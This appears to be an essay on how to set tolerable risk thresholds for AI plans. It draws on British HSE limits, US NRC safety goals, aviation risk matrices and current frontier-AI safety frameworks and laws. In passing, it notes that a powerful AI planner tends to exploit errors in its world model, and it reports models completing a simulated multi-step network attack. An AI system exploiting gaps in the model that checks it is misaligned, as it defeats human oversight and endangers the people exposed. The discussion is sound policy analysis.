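In a 1969 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring how much risk a society tolerates from its past behaviour. He assumed that a society finds a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies by trial and error, so accident statistics and spending figures would show what it tolerates. For each activity, Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with the benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply. He also found that the accepted risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

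Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reasoned similarly about workers. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), HSE observed that the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE made 1 in 1,000 a year its upper limit for workers.

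This method assumes that people have accepted any risk they put up with. A roofer may take a dangerous job because the town offers no other, or because nobody told him how dangerous it was. People who live beside a chemical works may never have made the choice that is supposed to reveal their preference. The method also can't be applied to a new technology, because there is no record yet of what risks people have put up with from it.

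HSE relied heavily on judgement as well as statistics to set its limit for the public. It thought it clear that nobody outside the industry should bear more than a tenth of the workers' maximum risk, which gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, though it noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Using Starr's ratio of 1,000 instead would have given 1 in a million.

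### What people say when asked

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants saw little relation between existing risks and benefits, and they thought most of the risks were too high. Both findings count against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. The participants accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities, but their answers also depended on how familiar and how dreaded a hazard was.

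Seventy-six members of a civic organisation cannot represent a country, and a larger sample would still leave other problems. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and survey respondents do not have to pay for the safety they ask for.

Regulators more often seek the public's views through consultations and public inquiries. HSE published its nuclear limits because Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, said that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion. A later inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for risk to members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted the stricter figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly meet it.

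Sometimes people want strict control of a risk that is already low. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guide that extended the nuclear approach to other hazards, gives an example. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers consulted on whether to license commercial adventure centres. Deaths had been rare, and Britain normally kept licensing for things like explosives and nuclear sites, but the consultation showed that people wanted it. The rules took effect in 1996, although a limit on individual risk would not have led to them.

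### A small addition to ordinary risks

HSE set its lower boundary, a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, by comparing it with everyday dangers. Below that level, HSE regards a risk as "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more precautions. A person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra 1 in a million raises it by a ten-thousandth. HSE compares the boundary with the risk of electrocution at home, which hardly anyone worries about.

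The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built its safety goals on the same idea. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency held two workshops, published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986. The policy states that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and it measures this with two numerical objectives:

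- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If an American's yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000 for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 for a fatal cancer, these objectives come to 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that people near a plant would then have no special reason for concern. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The NRC conceded that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the fraction is a judgement about what people will find negligible.

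Comparing a new risk with an old one does not justify imposing the new one. People live with cancer because they cannot avoid it, but that does not entitle a company to cause a little more. A limit set by such a comparison also depends on dangers unrelated to the technology, so a country with dangerous roads would get a laxer reactor standard than one with safe roads.

The average risk also depends on the area it covers. The draft cancer objective averaged over everyone within 50 miles, including many people who would receive very little radiation, which lowers the average. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, preferred ten miles. They also pointed out that the cancer objective limits only individual risk and does not account for the number of people exposed.

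These goals have less legal force than their precision suggests. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) reminded the commissioners that the 1986 statement was not a regulation, though it had influenced several. The NRC did not intend the goals to be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

### What extra safety costs

An economist would keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. This requires a price for a small reduction in the risk of death. In 2001, HSE used about £1 million per death prevented. If a measure lowers the risk for each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death on average, so by HSE's figure it is worth £10 per person. HSE stresses that the figure is not the value society or a court would put on a real person's life.

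How much to spend on preventing harm is open to argument. In 1983 the NRC adopted, for trial use, a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.) The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure is $10 million. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions, and the NRC left the guideline out of the final policy.

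HSE raises the more basic objection that weighing costs against benefits sets no maximum risk to individuals. If a plan is valuable enough, this method can justify exposing a few people to almost certain death, so any limit that protects individuals must have another basis.

### Why meeting the limit is not enough

HSE combines these methods. It sets a ceiling for each person's risk, whatever the benefits of the activity, and weighs costs below the ceiling.

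| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | Unacceptable, barring exceptional reasons |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

In the middle region, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk in this region is tolerable only if the operator has passed that test. HSE chose "tolerable" instead of "acceptable" because people live with a tolerable risk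 for the sake of some benefit while expecting the operator to keep reducing it.

Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every year, half of HSE's limit for the public. Over 20 years it will kill one of them on average. A new safety system costing £1.2 million would halve the risk and so prevent half a death, worth £500,000 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented. The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must install the system, because £1.2 million is less than £1.5 million. British law sets no such multiple, so the parties can argue about it in each case.

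The ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year rarely constrains firms. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was far lower, at about 1 in 13,000 in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE says that it derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control and that most industries do much better. Inspectors first ask whether a firm follows established good practice, regardless of its risk estimates.

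For an AI plan, a threshold ε supplies only the ceiling. To add the British duty, the checker would also have to compare the plan with every safer alternative it knows about and reject it unless, for each alternative:

extra cost of the safer plan > g × v × expected deaths it would prevent

Here v is the price of preventing a death and g is the multiple that counts as gross. Certificates alone cannot settle this comparison because they give only upper bounds. A plan with a certified risk of 3% may be safer than one with a certified risk of 1% if the first proof was looser. The checker would also need estimates of both risks.

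The United States may soon drop its nearest equivalent for radiation, the duty to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC has proposed abolishing this duty. The dose limits would stay, and operators would have to take stricter measures as workers' doses approached them. The NRC's chairman said the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard, and in July 2026 the agency expected to finish the rule within months. A fixed limit is easier to apply, and a program can check it, but if most operators already meet it easily, it gives them no reason to improve.

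Britain is keeping the duty but reconsidering how to apply it. A government taskforce reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become more burdensome than the risks warranted, and ministers accepted all 47 of its recommendations, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The plan includes a revised account of tolerable risk. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator also planned to publish new safety assessment principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The figures for nuclear sites may therefore change.

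### Graver outcomes get lower thresholds

Aviation regulators vary the likelihood they tolerate with the severity of the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. The matrix has five grades of severity and five of likelihood, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and marks some combinations as unacceptable.

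| Severity | Typical outcome | Unacceptable if the likelihood is |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, aircraft destroyed | Remote, occasional or frequent |
| Hazardous | Serious injury, major damage | Occasional or frequent |
| Major | Injuries, serious incident | Frequent |
| Minor | Nuisance, use of emergency procedures | (never) |
| Negligible | Little consequence | (never) |

The simplest reason for the slope is that expected harm is probability times severity. If a regulator tolerates an accident that kills one person at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, it can keep expected deaths the same for an accident that kills 100 by tolerating it at 1 in a million a year.

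Many people want a steeper slope than that. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident with 100 deaths would then count as about 250, and its tolerated frequency would be about 250 times lower than for a single death. Death counts also understate the damage from the largest accidents. HSE notes that an accident approaching the size of Chernobyl would make land and buildings unusable for a long time. A very large accident may also leave a society no chance to learn from it, as it could from many small ones.

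HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, which it took from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely more often than once in 5,000 years. A plant that exposed 1,000 neighbours to a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year would meet the individual limit and cause 0.1 deaths a year on average. If every accident killed 50 people, there would be one every 500 years on average, ten times as often as the large-accident criterion allows.

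How severely each person is harmed also matters. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, as Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. On that view, no number of bruises is as bad as one broken spine.

The societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues mention would give an AI specification the same structure:

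P(harm of grade s or worse | plan) ≤ ε(s)

The delivery robot described earlier has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a bruise and a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a broken bone. It would meet a limit of 1 in 100 for bruises but fail a limit of 1 in 100,000 for broken bones. It would pass if the only limit were 1 in 100 for any injury.

Clymer and colleagues recommend this kind of grading for AI, on a scale that might run from events causing 10 to 100 deaths up to the total disempowerment of humanity. But the lowest thresholds apply to events that no one has observed and that world models describe worst. A tolerated probability of one in a billion (a figure that aircraft engineers use per flight hour) would be far lower than any the developer could verify given the model's error, so the developer would have to remove the system's means of causing such an outcome.

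### Do the numbers transfer to AI plans?

Records of failures, known physical mechanisms and a fixed site helped regulators judge whether an installation met their limits. A verified AI plan has each of these to some degree.

HSE could compare its limits for workers with actual counts of deaths. Reactor meltdowns were too rare for that, so engineers estimated their probability by analysing the whole plant, using data on how often its parts failed. Analysts can use similar records for transformers and circuit breakers when they assess a plan for running an electricity grid. But the plan itself has no track record, because the planner may have only just produced it. Experience with earlier plans helps only if the new one would fail in similar ways, and HSE warns that a sample of past accidents can mislead when it includes accidents that developed differently.

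A verified plan is in some respects easier to analyse than a 1980s reactor, because its world model states every assumption and a proof covers every path the model allows. The weakness in both cases is what the analysis leaves out. HSE first estimated the probability of a large release of radiation at about 1 in a million a year, but raised the range to as much as 1 in 100,000 to allow for human error and other factors it could not then quantify. It judged that such factors would multiply the probability by less than ten in a well-designed plant, partly because reactors are slow. Automatic systems could manage the first half hour after a shutdown, which gave operators time to think. An AI system that switches power lines in milliseconds may not give operators that time.

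The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. A powerful planner presents a similar problem because, unlike a failing pump, it tends to exploit errors in the model. We can infer little from a factor of ten learned from reactors about how large an allowance to make for that exploitation.

A reactor also stays in one place. Inspectors know its design and its neighbours, and the operator rehearses an emergency plan with the local police and hospitals. An AI controller for one hospital's pumps would be similar, but copies of a software agent on the open internet could run in thousands of places at once. The specification could partly address this by limiting a certificate to a named site and period.

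Nuclear regulators also did not rely on a probability alone. The NRC wanted strong containment buildings and remote sites even when calculations showed that a meltdown was unlikely. If an AI system had to pass only a single gate that checks ε, its approval would depend on a probability alone, which no regulator has relied on in this way.

There is still a good case for borrowing the limits. A limit on a person's risk of death expresses how much protection that person is owed, which does not depend on whether a reactor or a robot creates the danger. The differences above make it harder to show that an AI plan meets the limit, but that justifies demanding better evidence rather than tolerating more deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West, writing mainly about military AI, argue that existing frameworks for safety-critical technology should cover AI failures, and that without agreed thresholds developers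 end up choosing their own. The nuclear limits at least went through inquiries and public comment.

HSE thought its approach suited other industries but did not expect the same figures to apply everywhere. It tolerates 1 in 10,000 only for a risk imposed "in the wider interest of society", and an AI plan that mainly profits its operator may not qualify. For such a plan, it would be hard to justify a starting figure above the 1 in 100,000 that HSE adopted for new nuclear stations.

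A risk figure can't be borrowed without its units. HSE's limits apply to one person's risk of death in a year, while Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that anyone comes to harm. In a town of 100,000 people, an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 means about ten deaths a year, so at least one death is nearly certain. Even at HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 10% if the deaths are independent, roughly a thousand times what Dalrymple's sample allows. Conversely, if a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one random resident, each person's risk is one in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower than if the 1 in 10,000 applied to each person.

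The limits also cover only deaths, and many boundary violations are not fatal. For harmful substances at work, HSE often could not relate exposure to a probability of illness, so it limited the concentration in the air instead. Where a substance had no identifiable safe level, HSE set a maximum that workplaces where exposure was hardest to control could reasonably achieve, and required firms to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. A specification could treat some violations the same way, for example by limiting how hard a robot may press against someone without first estimating how many people a given force would injure.

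## Who should set the threshold for an AI system's plans?

A checker can test whether a plan's risk is below ε, but somebody has to choose ε. At present AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to take with other people's safety. The choice could instead go to technical experts, a regulator or legislature, an assembly of ordinary citizens, or the people who would bear the risk.

Estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to tolerate are separate jobs. Two engineers may disagree about whether a plan's chance of killing someone is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, yet agree that no plan should go ahead if the chance is above 1 in 100,000. More data could settle the estimate, but data alone could not set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and that he saw rule by technical experts as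 a sign of autocracy. He did not keep strictly to this division himself, because he also recommended that the yearly risk of death from nuclear power be no more than about 1 in 10,000 per person.

### Developers

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its system can do and where its safeguards are weak. It can also revise a limit within weeks, while a legislature may need years. Governments have so far relied on this knowledge. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 developers promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU signed a parallel statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

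The promise let companies choose what kind of threshold to publish, and they chose capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a dangerous thing a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and commits the company to extra safeguards once a model can do it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, object that companies setting such thresholds look mostly at whether harm is possible and neglect how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want such a weapon and whether they can access the model. Readers of these policies therefore cannot tell what probability of disaster the company accepts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scores 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy only implies one.

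Letting developers choose the threshold creates a conflict of interest, because they profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Competition makes this worse. Several experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that companies would halt development after crossing a threshold, since their rivals might continue.

Thresholds for cyberattacks show how much can depend on one company's choice. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that Anthropic's safety policy had listed dangerous cyber capabilities but left the threshold undecided. In February 2026 the company dropped the category. Two months later its Mythos Preview model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, and OpenAI's published threshold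 led it to add safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026), but its policy had no cyber threshold that required this.

Developers can argue that publishing a limit in advance restrains them. Koessler and colleagues agree that a company finds it harder to talk itself into accepting a risk if it has already said how much is too much. However, the company then has a strong reason to underestimate the risk, for example by reporting 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 9,000 when the limit is 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a harm, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. A certificate would also help, unless the developer also writes the world model or defines "violation".

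Developers also choose what to compare their models with. Many report marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the baselines differ. One company may compare its model with human performance, another with its own previous model or a competitor's. If each company uses the latest rival model as its baseline, every release can look acceptable while the risk to the public keeps growing.

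Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced publicly accepted thresholds with weaker ones of their own, using competition with China as an excuse. They compare the companies' claims with a scale that engineers use to grade safety systems. At its strictest level, a system must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases where it is needed. AI companies instead claim, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise Google DeepMind for using a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) to produce a safety target. Engineers in other fields set the target first and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it.

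They are right about the order, since a developer can expect to meet a target drawn from its own safety argument. It is harder to show that the companies' thresholds are weaker. A company that states no probability has failed to give a limit that anyone can check or compare with the limit for a reactor. Their account of the past is also a little generous, since HSE relied heavily on its own judgement. But HSE's nuclear limits did go through public inquiries, and AI companies have faced nothing similar.

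### Technical experts

Independent experts could bring much of the same knowledge as the developer without having a stake in a release. They are also best placed to judge how likely a world model is to be wrong.

Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. Its survey of 111 AI experts found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Their lack of knowledge may explain their confidence, or people who see no danger may not bother to read about it. In either case, the threshold set by a panel of experts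 would depend heavily on who was chosen for the panel.

Even a panel that agreed on every probability would have to decide how to weigh deaths against benefits, how much to spend on safety and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues treat all three as questions of value. They cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The higher figure comes from British limits for transporting dangerous substances and the lower one from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. The difference in activities may explain some of this hundred-thousandfold gap, but better engineering data seems unlikely to close it.

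Experts have a clearer claim to authority once someone else has chosen the limit, because they can then estimate how much to allow for model error. Before that, they can warn legislators if nobody could verify a proposed limit.

### Regulators and legislatures

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Voters can remove a government, courts can review its decisions, and a law binds companies that would otherwise undercut more careful rivals. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents, rather than leaving it to individual companies.

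Regulators know less than developers about how AI systems work and how people use them. They may know more about threats, because governments have intelligence on who is trying to build weapons. Their lack of technical knowledge matters less for setting a limit than for enforcing it. A regulator can fix the permitted risk and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it, but someone then has to check the company's estimates. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators will need a lot of expertise for this and may have to make their own estimates. Certificates would make part of the checking easy, but inspectors would still have to examine the world model.

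National borders are a more serious difficulty. An AI system approved in one country may harm people in another, whose parliament had no say in the approval. A government could partly address this by giving people abroad the same protection as its own citizens. Otherwise a company could meet a strict limit at home by moving its riskiest plans elsewhere.

As of December 2026, no legislature or regulator appears to have set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe that frontier AI developers may risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports on a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation in 2024, begins by noting that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. The laws passed since then require companies to manage their risks but do not set the tolerated probability.

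California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest to setting a numerical threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definitions set a minimum severity but no maximum probability. SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own safety framework, so a company can comply by following a lax one. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers.

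Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company keeps to its threshold, but the threshold itself may still be a poor one.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should apply criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The margin has to allow for possibilities such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment or users getting around a safeguard. Developers also have to give their reasons for releasing a model. However, the Code lets them describe a risk in words such as "moderate" instead of as a percentage. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' own thresholds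 often lack the safety margin.

### Draft thresholds that a regulator could adopt

Koessler and colleagues describe how a tolerated risk could shape decisions even while risk estimates are poor. A regulator or company would first set the limit, for example that releasing a system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Analysts would then trace how a capability could lead to that harm. They would work out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Staff would test models against that level of capability, called the capability threshold, because testing a capability is much easier than estimating a risk.

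One recommendation is that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI systems but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. A gatekeeper that rejected every plan with a violation probability above ε and approved every plan below it would go against this recommendation. A certificate makes the risk estimate somewhat more reliable, but the world model behind it could still be wrong. It would be safer to let the gatekeeper reject plans on its own but require a human to approve any plan before it goes ahead.

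Anterola and colleagues took up the proposal in July 2026 and tried to derive common minimum thresholds, or floors, for three kinds of danger. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how freely the company releases the model. For cyberattacks, they start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring that increase below $1 billion, the damage figure in the state laws, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

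These figures are illustrations, as Anterola and colleagues say. They chose most of the inputs by judgement and left out the help that AI gives to defenders. The comparison with SB 53 is also inexact. The law's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of attacks, and 73% of it comes from phishing, business email scams and common malware. The calculation does not show that a public release would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

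Their proposed floor for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. To stop one lucky run from triggering this requirement, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This does not work with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, because its lower end is above zero after even one success. A regulator who wanted to rule out luck would have to require a minimum success rate.

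Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. The researchers also found no available test of AI models that covered every stage from planning to release, that several companies had validated and that current models had not yet mastered. They could only describe the evidence that a future floor would need. If a regulator announced a tolerated probability for AI-assisted pandemics today, nobody could show whether a company met it. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities seems more sensible until that changes.

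The floor for automated AI research limits speed instead of harm. A company would cross it if a model caused AI progress to run at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derived this from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's refers to a fivefold speed-up for several months, and Anthropic's to a doubling, which they take to last a year. Both give the same amount of extra progress, equal to one ordinary year:

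(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year

By their estimate, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend, well below the floor. But a company that kept progress at double the trend for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever crossing the floor. This gap already matters because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for a doubling, based on the progress it expected.

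A minimum standard taken from the most permissive company policy can stop a race to the bottom, and Anterola and colleagues leave companies free to be stricter. But developers would still decide how much risk the public bears, even if a regulator enforces the standard, because the regulator has only adopted a level of risk that developers were already willing to accept.

### Asking the public

If legitimacy comes from the public, the simplest method would be to ask people what probability they would accept. Surveys have asked related questions. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the audience at a Harvard event answered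 a very similar question before the talks began, the median was in the 40–60% band. People who attend AI risk events are probably more worried than most, so the audience's median is a poor guide to public opinion.

Other surveys have measured policy preferences. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies in June 2026, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered. In a survey experiment described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Left-right ideology predicted little, which suggests that agreement on a limit might be possible even if the parties agree on little else.

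None of these surveys measured what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate, and it can't be inferred from their forecasts. Someone who expects a 5% chance of disaster may think that even 0.001% would be too much. Standard survey tools also handle small probabilities badly. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. A respondent who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 had to choose between zero and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. A question about tolerated risk would need much finer steps, and people would need help to understand them.

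### A representative assembly

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens would have time to question engineers, the operator and people living near the site, and to compare the proposed risk with familiar ones before voting. Few members would have money at stake, and none would be seeking re-election.

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA tried to develop methods for this kind of decision. In October 2024 it invited researchers to work on several problems:

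- how a representative group could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds
- how to bargain when stakeholders have irreconcilable goals or tolerate different risks
- how to find out people's societal risk curves
- how to make organisations that develop such AI take account of the risks they impose on others.

The call offered £3.4m, about 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA planned to spend another £1m later to study how the resulting systems affect society.

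Dalrymple's programme funded six teams. Two of the projects bear directly on who chooses the threshold. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing AI specifications through public deliberation, and Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads one on combining people's safety preferences with methods from the theory of voting. The other four deal with the surrounding institutions:

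| Project | Leads |
|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Governance of organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
| Checking an AI system's safety while preserving privacy | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA |

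Suppose an assembly has to set a risk curve for an AI system that runs a regional power grid. Its members might accept an accident that kills ten or more people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 or more only once in ten million years. They could reach these figures by comparing concrete cases, such as the blackouts the system would prevent and the deaths that blackouts cause now, without starting from an opinion about a probability such as 10⁻⁷ per year.

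The organisers of an assembly have a lot of power over its result because they choose the witnesses, the comparisons and often the options. An operator who describes a risk as "one death in 200 years" will probably get a more favourable response than one who mentions that 50 sites will run the same system, which makes it one death every four years across all of them. Letting opponents of the plan choose half the witnesses would help limit the organisers' influence.

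Assembly members are also not accountable to anyone for a bad decision, and the government that called the assembly may ignore a good one. Ziosi and colleagues mention that critics use the term "pluralism washing" for technical methods that are presented as balancing many people's values but leave biases and inequalities of power untouched. An assembly that a developer pays for and can overrule could have the same problem. An assembly deserves more trust if it advises a legislature that must either adopt its limit or explain publicly why not. If its members still disagree about the number after weeks of discussion, they need a rule for combining their answers.

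### The people exposed

The people a plan might hurt have the most at stake. Their permission also matters because a crossing they have agreed to is not a boundary violation. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected among the criteria that other fields use for accepting a risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would block almost every plan, which in practice brings back the threshold of zero. Suppose a plan exposes 1,000 neighbours to a small risk, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. One person could stop a plan that prevents many deaths, or demand a large payment for agreeing to it.

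Identifying everyone exposed to a risk is also hard. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard whose list of people affected by driverless cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Nobody could draw up a complete list for a software agent on the open internet. Even if the people exposed agree to a risk, it may not be fair, as when a poor town accepts a dangerous plant because it needs the jobs.

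These problems count against an individual veto, but not against giving the people exposed a formal say. They know things that an assembly drawn from the whole country may miss, such as which street the children use to walk to school. Some rules already set tighter limits for places where a general limit would be too lax. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

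The law could therefore let people who face a plan's risks ask for a lower limit, while allowing only the legislature to raise it. Suppose a legislature, after hearing from an assembly, allows AI systems that control hospital pumps to expose each patient to a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000. Parents of babies in intensive care object that a small dosing error can kill a newborn, and the regulator lowers that ward's limit to 1 in a million. Independent experts then find that errors in the world model alone could add a risk of 1 in 200,000, which is within the general limit but five times the ward's. The developer must keep the system off the babies' pumps until it has a better model, but may use it elsewhere in the hospital if its certificate bounds the other risks tightly enough to keep the total within the general limit.

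## What if stakeholders tolerate different probabilities?

In the hospital example, one ward could have a stricter limit than the rest. Many plans can't be divided like that. When a plan exposes a whole town to the same danger, people with different tolerances have to live with a single level of risk.

### Personal limits and a common limit

A personal threshold is the highest probability of violation that someone will tolerate against herself. If rᵢ is the probability that a plan violates person i's boundary, and τᵢ (tau) is her threshold, the plan honours everyone's personal threshold when:

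rᵢ ≤ τᵢ for every person i

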